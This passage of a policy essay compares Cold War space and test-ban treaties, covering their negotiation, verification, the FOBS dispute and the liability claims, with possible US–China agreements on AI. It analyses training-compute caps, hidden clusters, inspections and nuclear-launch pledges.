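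The treaty left out larger demands, such as Egypt's proposal that space powers commit to providing facilities to countries without space programmes. William Tubman, the president of Liberia, also called for a moratorium of up to ten years on space exploration, arguing that poor countries would suffer from the great powers' mistakes without having any say in them. The space powers did not stop launching, and Liberia was not among the committee's 28 members.

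The meeting records show that the two superpowers supplied nearly all of the treaty's articles, and that the other delegations decided some of the questions on which the superpowers disagreed. The smaller states therefore had real influence, but only over outcomes that at least one superpower could accept. Neither of two existing accounts fits these records very well. *Two nations, a horrible accident, and the urgent need*, a magazine article by Khari Johnson, describes diplomats at the UN looking for a way to contain the two superpowers after Sputnik. Others have treated the treaty as a bargain between the superpowers, with the other states as an audience.

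Approval came quickly once tracking was settled. On 8 December, Johnson (1966) confirmed in *Statement by the President Announcing the Reaching of an Agreement* that the members of COPUOS had agreed on a text. The General Assembly's Political Committee backed it unanimously on 17 December, and the full Assembly did so two days later. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Assembly also asked the American, British and Soviet governments to open the treaty for signature as soon as possible. Sixty states signed on 27 January 1967.

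U.S. senators worried that the Soviet Union would cheat on the weapons ban, and Strom Thurmond said the Soviets saw the treaty as a scrap of paper. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, assured senators that the treaty would not stop American military work in space. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to 0 on 25 April 1967. When it entered into force that October, Johnson said that 84 nations intended to keep space exploration peaceful.

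### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The nuclear test ban of 1963 followed a different order. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were trying to ban all nuclear tests but disagreed over how to detect underground explosions. The Soviet Union offered three automatic seismic stations on the territory of the nuclear powers and two or three inspections, according to an internal history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In April 1963 the United States and Britain asked for seven stations and seven on-site inspections a year. The two sides could not agree, so the three governments left out underground tests and banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963 and then opened it to all states.

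The closed method did better if judged only by the number of parties. UNOOSA counted 126 parties to the test ban at the start of 2025, ten more than the Outer Space Treaty had. More than a hundred governments joined a treaty that three powers had written without them. Most of these governments had no nuclear weapons programme, so they gave up nothing by joining and could expect less radioactive fallout.

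Joining the ban would have been a large sacrifice for France and China, which were still developing their arsenals. They would have had to give up atmospheric testing while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had already carried out far more tests, continued underground. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, little more than a year after the signing. The State Department's *Release of Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964-1968, Volume XI* (1997) describes how much this heightened American fears about the spread of nuclear weapons. France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty moved the three original parties' tests underground, which was a large gain because they had carried out nearly all the explosions up to then, but it did not bind France and China, the two states that most needed to test.

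France and China probably stayed out of the 1963 test ban more because of what it required than because they had no seat at the talks. The Outer Space Treaty provides only weak evidence that a seat made the difference. France sat on COPUOS, argued over the drafts and later became a party, but the People's Republic of China also joined, in 1983, although it had no seat at the UN in 1966. Unlike the test ban, the Outer Space Treaty did not require either government to abandon a programme it was counting on. If the three powers had invited France and China to the test ban talks, the most likely result would have been a weaker ban or none.

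A closed negotiation therefore works well for states that would lose little by joining, but poorly for those that would have to give something up. Negotiators can usually tell in advance which group a government is in. The three nuclear powers knew that France was testing and chose to make a treaty without it rather than wait.

### Three routes for a US–China text

The United States and China have so far discussed AI mainly with each other, so they will have to decide when to bring in other states if the talks ever produce a text. They could settle the text between themselves and then open it to others, as with the test ban. They could bring a joint draft, or two similar ones, to a UN body, as with the Outer Space Treaty. Or they could negotiate with many states from the start.

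An agreement to report AI incidents and share testing methods is well suited to bilateral negotiation. The two governments would be exchanging embarrassing and sometimes secret information, and each would speak more freely with one counterpart than with a hundred. The agreement would also work without a third country's help. Other states could join later with little difficulty, much as most parties to the test ban did.

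The two powers could sign a treaty and only then find out that other states won't accept it. Suppose Beijing asked that any country whose data centres serve American AI companies also serve Chinese ones on equal terms. This would be close to the Soviet clause on tracking stations, and it isn't far-fetched after the latest US restrictions on overseas data centres. Even if Washington agreed for its own territory, it could not promise the same for the countries that host the data centres. They would have their own contracts and security concerns, and some would rather stay out of the treaty than take on an open-ended duty. In 1966, the countries hosting tracking stations were at the negotiations and could object before the text was final.

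States outside a deal between two powers may also distrust it. In its October 1966 memorandum, the State Department expected China to allege collusion merely because Johnson received Gromyko. The department also listed worsening the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing among the meeting's aims. Governments developing their own frontier models might likewise suspect that a US–China agreement was meant to preserve the two countries' lead, and the suspicion would be fair if the agreement limited training rather than only requiring reporting.

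Taking a bilateral draft to a UN body would give other states the chance to remove such clauses and would make it harder for them to call the result a private bargain. This route worked well for the Outer Space Treaty, which the General Assembly approved a little over seven months after Johnson proposed it. But conditions were unusually favourable, because the two drafts already overlapped heavily thanks to the UN resolutions. The closest counterpart to those resolutions for frontier AI is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which the United States and China both endorsed, but it describes risks and sets almost no rules of conduct that a treaty could copy.

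COPUOS has also grown to about four times the 28 members it had when it wrote the Outer Space Treaty. A new UN committee on AI could well be as large, which would make consensus much harder to reach. Each founding power would also have to accept that it might be nearly alone on some issues, as the Soviet Union was over tracking. In 1966 the United States could count on many allies on the committee, an advantage it might not have in a large UN body today. That gives Washington a practical reason to distrust the UN route, in addition to President Trump's opposition to global rules, while China says it prefers the UN.

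Opening negotiations to many states from the start is arguably the fairest option. Countries that host data centres, buy AI services or fear harm from a runaway model would shape their own obligations, and negotiators would learn early which duties were unacceptable. Carvalho Silos's complaint about atomic energy, that everyone shared the risks but few shared the benefits, applies almost unchanged to AI.

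The main drawback is time. The Legal Subcommittee was already discussing the rescue of astronauts and liability for damage in its early sessions, without a near-complete text from the two powers to start from. The Assembly adopted the Rescue Agreement only at the end of 1967 and the Liability Convention in 1971. Part of the delay came from the subject, since rules on compensation need much more detail than general principles. The Outer Space Treaty moved faster partly because it avoided such detail. It has only a short article on liability and no procedure for settling disputes, because the two powers had been unable to agree on one. Even so, the eight or nine years that the Liability Convention took would be a very long time for AI, where a new generation of models appears every few months.

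For an agreement that limits training or controls chips, the best choice is probably a version of the second route that consults a smaller group of states partway through. Washington and Beijing would first agree on most of a draft. Before closing it, they would take it to the governments whose cooperation it depends on, namely those of countries that host large data centres, make advanced chips or chipmaking machines, or have their own frontier developers. The negotiators of 1966 did something like this for Article X, working out the final wording with the countries that already hosted American stations. A vote in the General Assembly could come last, as it did then.

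The founding powers would have to show other states the draft while still willing to change it. If they waited until both leaders had signed, a host country that objected to one clause could only accept the whole text or stay out, because changing it would reopen every compromise between Washington and Beijing.

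## Choosing what to ban and how to check it

Only Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty deals with weapons. Its first paragraph bars parties from placing objects carrying nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, installing such weapons on the Moon or another celestial body, or stationing them in space in any other way. The second paragraph sets stricter rules for the Moon and other celestial bodies. Parties may use them only for peaceful purposes, and may not build military bases or fortifications there, test weapons of any kind or hold military manoeuvres, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

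Most military activity in space stayed legal. In 1967 Senator Frank Carlson asked Goldberg what a weapon of mass destruction was. Goldberg described a weapon that could cause destruction on the scale of a nuclear one and added, "It does not relate to a conventional weapon." Japan's space agency, JAXA, reprints the exchange on its page *Weapon of Mass Destruction*. A state may therefore put a satellite with guns or ordinary explosives into orbit, or shoot down satellites from the ground. Article IV also does not cover intercontinental missiles, which pass through space without entering orbit, so both superpowers kept their whole arsenals. India's delegation had called the omission of conventional weapons "disastrous", according to *The Province of All Mankind*.

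Spy satellites stayed legal too, and they later became a main tool for checking arms treaties. Ancona (2025), in *"Astropolitics" and weaponisation of space*, reports that the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles until photographs from the Corona satellites, which first succeeded in August 1960, suggested it had 10 to 25. If negotiators had reserved all of space for peaceful purposes, as India and Brazil wanted, they might have cast doubt on the legality of the satellites each power used to watch the other.

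At the signing, Johnson called the Outer Space Treaty a first firm step towards keeping space "free forever from the implements of war" (LBJ Library, *Remarks at the Signing of the Treaty on Outer Space*, 1967). He was expressing a hope for later treaties more than describing this one.

### Visits on the Moon, none in orbit

Article XII opens stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other parties "on a basis of reciprocity", after reasonable advance notice (text in Space Studies Institute, *SPS International Agreements*). American delegates worried that Moscow could read "reciprocity" as allowing a state that never asked to see anyone else's base to refuse to show its own. They accepted the phrase because they believed any such attempt to dodge a visit would be obvious, according to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*. Johnson then told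 the public that the treaty "guarantees access to all areas and installations of celestial bodies", which overstated the clause.

The concession gave up little, since nobody had a base on the Moon to visit or hide. NASA, the only US agency that might have carried out an inspection, estimated that its astronauts could land only near the Moon's equator and travel no more than half a mile from their craft.

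The treaty provides for no inspection in orbit, where a hidden bomb would have mattered far more, and neither power proposed any. The Soviet Union had accepted the 1963 UN resolution against orbiting nuclear weapons only on condition that nobody would inspect payloads before launch. The United States was just as protective, presumably because of its spy satellites. The Space Review reports that American negotiators were instructed to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement.

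Officials in Washington then argued that the treaty did not forbid inspection either. They reasoned that inspecting a satellite up close was not harmful interference, and that the treaty protected peaceful activities, which did not include putting a bomb in orbit. The State Department's legal adviser added that a country with strong reason to suspect a weapon could challenge the owner and, if still in doubt, take steps to protect itself.

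American officials had almost no means of inspecting satellites. Program 437, which used Thor missiles, needed 36 hours of tracking data before a launch, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Program 922 was more promising because its designers meant it to approach satellites closely, and planners considered fitting it with detectors for nuclear material. But it lost its funding as the Vietnam War shifted budgets, and it never flew a test. When asked what it could contribute, NASA pointed out that a suspect satellite might be booby-trapped.

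### What the administration told the Senate

The Johnson administration said publicly that it could check compliance well enough for national security, but its officials were franker in private. A Pentagon memo of February 1967 expressed very high confidence in detecting launches and said that the United States could easily spot satellites in low orbits. But telling an armed satellite from a harmless one was a serious technical problem, and a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify. In September 1966, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had accepted the treaty but put on record that the country could not verify whether weapons of mass destruction were in orbit. General Wheeler repeated the worry to the Senate. *The Orbital Bombing System*, a document in the CIA's archive, quotes him saying that only "intensified U.S. efforts" to detect and verify orbiting weapons could answer the threat.

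Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense, conceded to senators that the Soviet Union could put a small number of nuclear weapons in orbit without the United States knowing, but said that so few would not be a significant threat.

Officials had worked out the reasoning in a December 1966 paper. A single weapon in space would not upset the strategic balance, because each side already had so many on the ground and at sea. To gain an advantage from orbit, a state would need many weapons and supporting equipment, which would be extremely hard to hide. The argument also depended on detecting such a system early. In 1963 American intelligence agencies judged that Moscow could launch one or a few nuclear-armed satellites with existing hardware, but they expected to see tests of a reliable system at least a year or two before it was ready, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence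 Estimate, NIE 11–9–63* (1963).

So the administration claimed only that it would catch any violation large enough to matter, and catch it in time to respond. The Senate accepted this.

### The Soviet orbital bomb

In November 1967, less than four weeks after the Outer Space Treaty entered into force, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and falls on its target. A FOBS warhead enters a low orbit about 100 miles up, and a rocket slows it so that it drops before completing one orbit. It could reach the United States from the south, behind early-warning radars that faced north. Time's *The Space Bomb* (1967) reported that American trackers had followed eleven such launches since September 1966. The first fully successful launch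 came two days before the Soviet ambassador signed the treaty.

McNamara told reporters that the weapon was a poor one because a missile used this way would carry a fraction of its normal payload and hit much less accurately (LBJ Library, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, 1967). He thought the likely targets were American bomber bases, since bombers need warning to get off the ground. He said new over-the-horizon radars would restore about fifteen minutes of that warning.

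He also said that the tests did not break the treaty. The administration gave three reasons:

- There was no evidence that the test vehicles carried nuclear warheads.
- The treaty did not forbid a state to develop or test a system that could carry them.
- The vehicles came down before completing an orbit.

Secretary of State Rusk told all American diplomatic posts in a cable that even a FOBS test with a live warhead would not break the treaty, because the warhead would never complete an orbit.

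Edward Welsh, who ran the White House's space council, disagreed the day after McNamara spoke. The LBJ Library's *Further Thoughts on FOBS* (2025) reproduces his memo. Welsh pointed out that Article IV does not mention a full orbit. An object is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to go round the Earth, and bringing it down early does not change that. He agreed that an empty test vehicle was legal, but thought that one with a nuclear warhead would violate the article.

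Welsh's reading fit the treaty's wording better, but the administration had a fair argument about the article's purpose, since Goldberg had told the Senate in March that the ban on placing "any object" in orbit meant satellites, according to the Space Studies Institute page. Officials said the article was aimed at bombs orbiting overhead in peacetime as a threat, whereas a state would launch a nuclear-armed FOBS only in war, like any other missile.

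They also had political motives. A statement that National Security Council staff drafted for a senator warned that making charges of violation Washington could not prove would make the United States appear to be using the treaty for tactical advantage, and would damage the treaty's standing in the world. The Space Review attributes the lenient reading mainly to the negotiations on the much more important Non-Proliferation Treaty, for which Johnson needed Soviet cooperation. The reading also kept American options open. Rusk's cable noted that the United States would not feel constrained by the space treaty if it ever wanted a FOBS of its own.

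White House staff disagreed about whether the weapon was harmless. Robert Ginsburgh feared that the Soviets could use it to pin down American missiles by exploding warheads over the launch sites for hours, until bombers arrived to destroy the missiles. Spurgeon Keeny replied that this would need a nuclear explosion every minute or so for up to ten hours and would use up much of the Soviet missile force. He cited radar trials in which the new system had detected 18 of 20 comparable launches by day and 13 of 18 at night. Ginsburgh answered that the night figure was only about 70 percent. A government that relies on the argument that a violation would not matter should expect its own experts to dispute it, even when they have the same data.

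The Soviet Union went on testing fractional orbital missiles until 1971. *The Province of All Mankind* cites a 1991 report by Russia's strategic missile forces that attributed the programme's slowdown to the lack of an effective American missile defence to evade, not to international law. The SALT II treaty, which the two powers signed in 1979 but the Senate never approved, banned these missiles by name. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a new missile, the Sarmat, with an animation of it approaching the United States from the south. The State Department accused Russia of breaking a different treaty, on intermediate-range missiles, and did not mention Article IV, so the reading of that article that Johnson's officials had adopted in a few days still held after half a century.

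### Did the treaty ban only what nobody wanted?

Sceptics think the treaty was easy to keep because it required so little. The historian Walter McDougall, writing during the debate over Ronald Reagan's space-based missile defence plan, called it "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space. The political scientist Everett Dolman, who theorised that a state could dominate the Earth by controlling key regions of space, calls it a "slick diplomatic maneuver" that gave the United States time. Many scholars agree that missiles on land and at sea were better than bombs in orbit, and that neither power would have signed otherwise.

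McNamara's news conference supports them. He said that the United States had studied a FOBS some years earlier, and that civilian and military leaders had agreed there was no need for one. A country gives up little by promising not to do something it has already decided against.

Stephen Buono, the historian who wrote *The Province of All Mankind*, replies that the treaty met real opposition. Air Force leaders had spent years planning for war in space. Buono also argues that the treaty gave critics of later weapons, from FOBS to Reagan's missile defences, a platform, and that without it rivalry might have pushed both governments towards the Air Force's vision. The opposition shows that some people wanted weapons in orbit, but not that either government would have paid for them. His claim that the treaty helped later critics is more persuasive, though hard to measure.

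The best evidence against the sceptics is that Article IV ruled out at least one weapon that part of the US government wanted, a nuclear-armed missile interceptor in orbit. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs had sought wording that would leave room for such interceptors, but the drafters prevented this by naming nuclear weapons as well as weapons of mass destruction. When the New York Times reported in June 1967 that the Pentagon was planning such a system, the State Department concluded internally that it would break the treaty, because nobody could tell a defensive nuclear weapon in orbit from an offensive one.

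The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom generalised the sceptics' suspicion in a 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* Other scholars had noticed that states keep most of their treaties most of the time with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs and his co-authors replied that states mostly sign treaties that require little change. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it moves a state from what it would have done without it. A deep agreement gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs a credible punishment to survive. High compliance with a shallow agreement is therefore almost no evidence that the same states could keep a deep one.

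Article IV fits this description well. No state is known to have broken its nuclear ban, even though the treaty has no inspection in orbit and no penalties. The United States gave up an option it had mostly rejected, and the Soviet Union still built the one weapon it wanted that came close to violating the ban.

But a ban that requires no sacrifice when states sign it may become a burden later. In 1962 an American test called Starfish Prime exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead high above the Pacific. Ancona reports that it permanently disabled at least seven satellites, and the Bulletin counts only 24 in orbit at the time. About 14,000 commercial and military objects now orbit the Earth, and armies and economies depend on them. A state that relies on satellites less than its rivals do could gain a lot from a single nuclear weapon in orbit. American officials have said since 2024 that Russia is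 developing a satellite to carry one, which Russia denies. If they are right, Article IV now forbids something a founding power wants, and the article's long record of compliance is a poor guide to whether states will keep complying.

### A rule for deciding when a ban is safe to sign

Vance's answer to the Senate can be put as a general rule. A government can safely sign a ban if the largest violation it is likely to miss is clearly smaller than one that would decide the contest, and if it would see a growing violation in time to respond. To apply the rule, it has to estimate the size of both violations.

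American intelligence thought it might miss a few bombs in orbit, far fewer than an attacker would have needed to destroy American nuclear forces. McNamara said that the United States had about 40 bomber bases and that destroying them would take a very substantial number of warheads. Even then, submarines and missiles in silos would have remained to strike back.

The rule gives a less reassuring result for biological weapons. The 1972 convention that bans them has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union secretly developed them until defectors exposed the programme (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). A government could miss an entire programme, since a weapons laboratory may look much like a vaccine laboratory. The United States was arguably still safe, because its nuclear weapons would have deterred an attack, but the ban itself failed. A government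 can use Vance's rule to judge whether it would stay safe if the other side cheated, but the rule doesn't help it predict whether the other side will comply.

When weapons could decide a war, governments have insisted on much stricter checks. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow limited long-range nuclear missiles. START I allowed routine and short-notice inspections and let each side station inspectors around the clock at certain facilities, where they checked every vehicle large enough to hold a banned item. Such access depends on good relations. Russia stopped inspections under the successor treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. Both countries said they would still respect the limits, but neither could confirm the other's compliance as well as before.

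A government also has to repeat the calculation as technology changes. Vance did not have to consider what one explosion would do to thousands of satellites. Checking has also become harder, since the Bulletin reports more than 48,600 tracked objects in space.

### Working the rule for a cap on training compute

The most detailed text to test this on is the draft treaty described earlier, from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would cap new training runs at 10^24 operations and further training of existing models at 10^23. The largest cluster that could stay unmonitored, 16 Nvidia H100 chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025.

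Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the ceiling. The table extends those figures to larger clusters that a state might hide. The last column gives the researchers' view of how easily others could find data centres of each size.

| Size of the hidden cluster (in H100s) | Time to reach the banned level of 10^24 | Operations in one year | How hard it is to find |
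|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 5 × 10^23 | Legal and unmonitored |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 × 10^24 | Possibly quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 × 10^25 | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 × 10^26 | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 3 × 10^27 | Easy |

The scaling assumes that the chips run at half their maximum speed, as Scher and colleagues assume for 16 chips, that larger clusters work as efficiently as small ones, and that nobody notices for a year. It also assumes that a determined state could hide a cluster of at most about 1,000 chips. That number is a guess based on the word "unclear", and it matters more than any other. At 2025 prices, that many chips would cost about $31 million, which is very little for a government.

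On these assumptions, the largest violation likely to go undetected is about 3 × 10^25 operations, or about 30 times the cap. That is about one and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and six to eight times Scher and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open models from 2025. Whether a violation of that size would determine who wins the contest depends on what the parties are trying to prevent.

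If the aim is only to stop either power from pulling ahead, the cap would probably work. Both powers would keep the models they had trained before the treaty, and the best of those used much more computation than GPT-4. A cheater who trained a new model from scratch on 1,000 hidden chips would probably end up behind models that everyone could legally run.

But a cheat would probably take a frontier model it already had and train it further. In a year, the hidden cluster could do about 300 times as much further training as the limit allows. By the same arithmetic, a legal cluster of 16 chips would reach the limit in 73 days. Nobody can say with confidence how much an extra 3 × 10^25 operations would improve a strong model, so negotiators should treat further training as the weak point of the cap.

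Better algorithms would weaken the threshold more. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run that needed 1,000 chips when the treaty began would need about 37 after three years. In less than four years it would fit on 16, the number anyone could own without monitoring. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting regulators revise the threshold quickly and lowering it whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computation. But a lower threshold is harder to police because it means looking for smaller clusters.

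That is why the draft bans research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues expect to check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This is the least convincing part of the scheme, because research has no power lines or cooling towers to photograph, and where AI systems do the research there may be few people to interview.

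Vance's reasoning doesn't work if the aim is to prevent superintelligence altogether. He could dismiss a few bombs because each added little to a very large stock. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of even one superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange, so for them a single successful violation would defeat the agreement's purpose. They also say that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. A government that shares their fears therefore cannot show that any violation it might miss is small enough to be safe. It can only try to detect violations as small as possible, which is why Scher and colleagues chose such low limits. A government that doesn't share those fears would see no reason to accept limits this strict.

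### How inspectors would check an AI limit

A cap on training and a ban on bombs in orbit are hard to check for a similar reason. In the 1960s the United States could see every satellite in low orbit but couldn't tell what was inside. Large data centres are just as visible from their size and power use, but the same chips can run an existing model, which the draft allows, or train a new one, which it may forbid, and the two look much alike from outside.

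The draft therefore requires on-site inspections. Each party would have 120 days to list its large clusters and move them into declared facilities, where inspectors could use cameras and electricity measurements to judge what the chips were doing. Before any run above 10^22 operations, the developer would hand over its training code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve the run in writing. To find undeclared chips, governments would use sales records, power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers.

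Less intrusive methods may come later. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that enforce a built-in limit on operations, or that stop working unless someone renews a licence. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to build versions that could withstand a hostile government.

Governments have found this kind of access very hard to accept. In 1966 the United States would have left the talks rather than let anyone near its satellites. Wasil and colleagues note that it later rejected a method for checking the biological weapons ban because it feared for companies' proprietary information. AI inspections would show each power's inspectors the training methods of the other's leading companies. The two countries are competing partly over those methods, so they could find it harder to agree on inspections than on the cap.

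Negotiators would also need to guard against activities that, like FOBS, comply with a treaty's wording but defeat its purpose. A developer might call a large training run fine-tuning, or spread it over many small clusters that each fall below the limit. The draft covers both cases by counting any process that adjusts a model's parameters as training, including fine-tuning, and by treating chips as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they work on a job together. It also presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

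Even with good definitions, someone must decide whether a violation has occurred. In 1967 the American government decided alone, and it had other business with Moscow to protect. Under the draft, a council must approve challenge inspections, which one party demands at a suspected site. The council initially consists of the United States and China and makes these decisions by consensus. Read alone, this provision would let either power block an inspection of itself. Even without a veto, a government in the middle of trade talks might choose to ignore an illegal cluster. Vance's rule works only if governments act on what they detect, and the FOBS episode gives some reason to doubt that they will.

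### Cheap bans and costly ones

The closest thing in AI to the ban on orbital bombs is a promise to keep AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control that decision. Neither government seems to want to give up human control, so the promise requires almost no sacrifice today.

The promise is also impossible to check, because nobody outside a country's nuclear command can see what its software does, and software is easier to hide than a warhead in a satellite. Yet the promise passes Vance's test. A state that secretly let a machine decide would gain some speed, but no extra missiles and no better aim. The main danger is an accident, and that danger would be no smaller without an agreement. Speed might matter more to a government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike. The Soviet Union feared this in the 1980s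 and built a system called Perimeter, which automated part of the chain of command for retaliation.

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described a broader pledge to keep humans in any military decision that AI makes. This would require both armies to give up something they want, because drones that choose targets without waiting for an operator may win battles. A violation would be as hard to detect as a violation of a nuclear launch pledge, and it could be decisive on a battlefield. Negotiators who want a pledge they can sign without inspections should limit it to nuclear launch.

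A duty to report AI incidents falls in between. A government could conceal an incident, and some probably would, but one concealed incident is unlikely to shift the balance between the two powers. They could agree to this duty with little verification, as long as they expected some underreporting.

Limits on training would require large sacrifices. Those that Scher and colleagues list for their own plan include lost benefits from better AI, losses for industry and financial markets, and the end of the American lead. Downs and his co-authors' argument implies that sacrifices this large need real enforcement. The draft provides for sanctions against violators and, if those fail, for action to disrupt their work. The Outer Space Treaty has no comparable provisions, and the two powers' good record under Article IV is not evidence that they would comply with limits on training.

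A ban that required states to give up little could still prepare the way for one that required more. Buono cites the historian Hal Brands, who argues that ratifying the Outer Space Treaty created an atmosphere that made more ambitious agreements possible, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the missile treaties of 1972. The order of events fits his argument, though the superpowers had other reasons to want those treaties. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with transparency and confidence-building before setting any limits.

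For that to work, the early agreement should use some of the procedures that the later one will need. A pledge about nuclear launch wouldn't do this, because inspectors would have nothing to check. The two governments could learn more from a small trial in which each declared one data centre and let the other's technicians test whether they could tell training from ordinary use. Failure would do little harm at that scale, and it would show both sides, before either had given anything up, how large a violation they might miss.

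## Giving states outside the founding group a reason to join

Most of the states that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted in their space treaties had no rockets and no plans to build any. After the Outer Space Treaty, COPUOS wrote three treaties with much more specific duties, and each gave a state without rockets a different reason to join.

| Treaty | Duties of a state that launches nothing | What it gains | Could it get this without joining? |
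|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue Agreement | Help astronauts who land there, return them, and recover space hardware on request | The launching state must make dangerous debris safe and pay for recovering hardware | Only as a favour |
| Liability Convention | Almost none | Compensation for damage on the ground without proof of fault | Partly, under a vaguer rule in the Outer Space Treaty |
| Registration Convention | None until it launches a satellite or has one launched | Help in identifying an object that has caused damage | Mostly, because the UN register is public |

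### The Rescue Agreement and the promise attached to it

The Rescue Agreement mainly serves the states that send people into space. Dembling and Arons (1968), in *The Treaty on Rescue and Return of Astronauts and Space Objects*, wrote that, apart from the general interest in saving lives, it offered "little practical benefit" to countries without space programmes. The only major gain they saw for those countries was the right to demand help with dangerous debris. Under the UN General Assembly's *Agreement on the Rescue of Astronauts, the Return of Astronauts* (1967), if a state has reason to believe that a space object on its territory is hazardous, the launching state must act immediately to remove the danger, under that state's direction. The launching state also pays for the recovery and return of its hardware, but not for the rescue of its astronauts, because the drafters treated that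 like saving life at sea.

Smaller countries objected to the imbalance. The two powers had settled the text in fifteen bilateral meetings in autumn 1967 and presented it to the Legal Subcommittee on 14 December. Japan's delegate, Otsuka, said he had received it only the day before, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Eighty-Sixth Meeting* (1968). He asked what a launching state would owe if an unmanned spacecraft crashed and killed hundreds of people. Under the draft, the country where it fell would have to return the wreckage but would have no detailed rules for claiming compensation. Iran's delegate also thought the rescue and liability agreements belonged together.

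United Nations records show that India had already suggested in 1966 that the Outer Space Treaty enter into force at the same time as detailed agreements on liability and rescue. Dembling and Arons report that in 1967 several delegations hinted they would sign the rescue text only if a liability treaty followed, because they feared that the space powers would otherwise lose interest. The American delegate called the two "paired agreements" and promised serious negotiations. The General Assembly adopted the Rescue Agreement on 19 December 1967 by 115 votes to none. The same resolution told COPUOS to finish the liability text by the start of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 1968, but COPUOS finished it three years late.

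The ratification dates give mixed evidence on whether states carried out the threat. About fifty states had joined before the Assembly adopted the Liability Convention in November 1971, according to the Dutch government's register (Overheid.nl, *Agreement on the rescue of astronauts, the return of astronauts*), so roughly half of today's members did not wait for it. Iran was one of them. Of the 28 states on COPUOS, 17 had joined by then and three never did. The other eight (Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Italy and Japan) joined between 1973 and 1986. Some of them may have been holding out for compensation, but others may just have been slow.

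States that joined the Rescue Agreement early probably did so because it placed little burden on them. Parties to the Outer Space Treaty had already promised to help astronauts and to return them and their spacecraft. The Rescue Agreement required a state to take only the steps it found "practicable" to recover hardware that landed on its territory, and left it in charge of any search there. Most governments could also expect never to have to do any of this, and launching states have dealt with nearly all accidents themselves.

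### What Canada received for Cosmos 954

Under the Liability Convention's no-fault rule, a victim on the ground has to show where the object came from and what damage it did, but not that anyone was careless. Canada made the first claim between states for a falling space object after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canadian territory on 24 January 1978.

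The debris fell across 124,000 square kilometres of northern Canada, according to the Canadian government's page *COSMOS 954*. The Soviet Union had given no warning. Later that day its ambassador said that any pollution would be local and insignificant, but some of the fragments Canadian searchers found were radioactive enough to kill. The search and clean-up costs below are rounded from Canada's statement of claim, reprinted in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981).

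| | Canada spent | Canada claimed |
|---|---|---|
| January to April 1978 | C$12.05 million | C$4.41 million |
| April to October 1978 | C$1.92 million | C$1.63 million |
| Total | C$13.97 million | C$6.04 million |
| Soviet payment, agreed in April 1981 | | C$3.00 million |

Canada received half of what it claimed and just over a fifth of what it had spent. Schwartz and Berlin (1982) explain in *After the Fall* that Canada claimed only its extra costs, not what it would have paid for staff and equipment anyway. It also claimed no interest and nothing for about $3 million of American help.

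Canada's claim listed no injuries or wrecked buildings. Canada argued that radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that it could recover the cost of restoring the land. That argument never went before a claims commission. Talks began almost a year after Canada filed its claim in 1979, and the settlement came more than three years after the crash. The agreement settles "all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite without mentioning the Liability Convention or admitting legal liability.

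Even so, the no-fault rule made Canada's task much easier. Canada only had to prove where the debris came from, not that Soviet engineers had designed or operated the reactor badly, which would have been very hard to prove from outside. One fragment carried Cyrillic lettering, and Soviet officials admitted the satellite was theirs.

The convention's claims procedure was weaker than its liability rule. A claims commission's awards are not automatically binding, so Canada could not have forced Moscow to pay the full sum. Canada had abstained, along with Iran, Japan and Sweden, when the General Assembly adopted the convention.

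The convention gave other countries free insurance against damage from falling debris, and it was cheap for the launching states too, because such damage was rare. A newspaper count that Schwartz and Berlin cite found at least 45 earlier cases of one country's missile or satellite debris turning up in another, and the only known casualty was a cow in Cuba. When the American space station Skylab scattered debris over Australia in 1979, Australia made no claim, although NASA's lawyer had already said the United States would pay for any damage.

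### Why fewer states joined the Registration Convention

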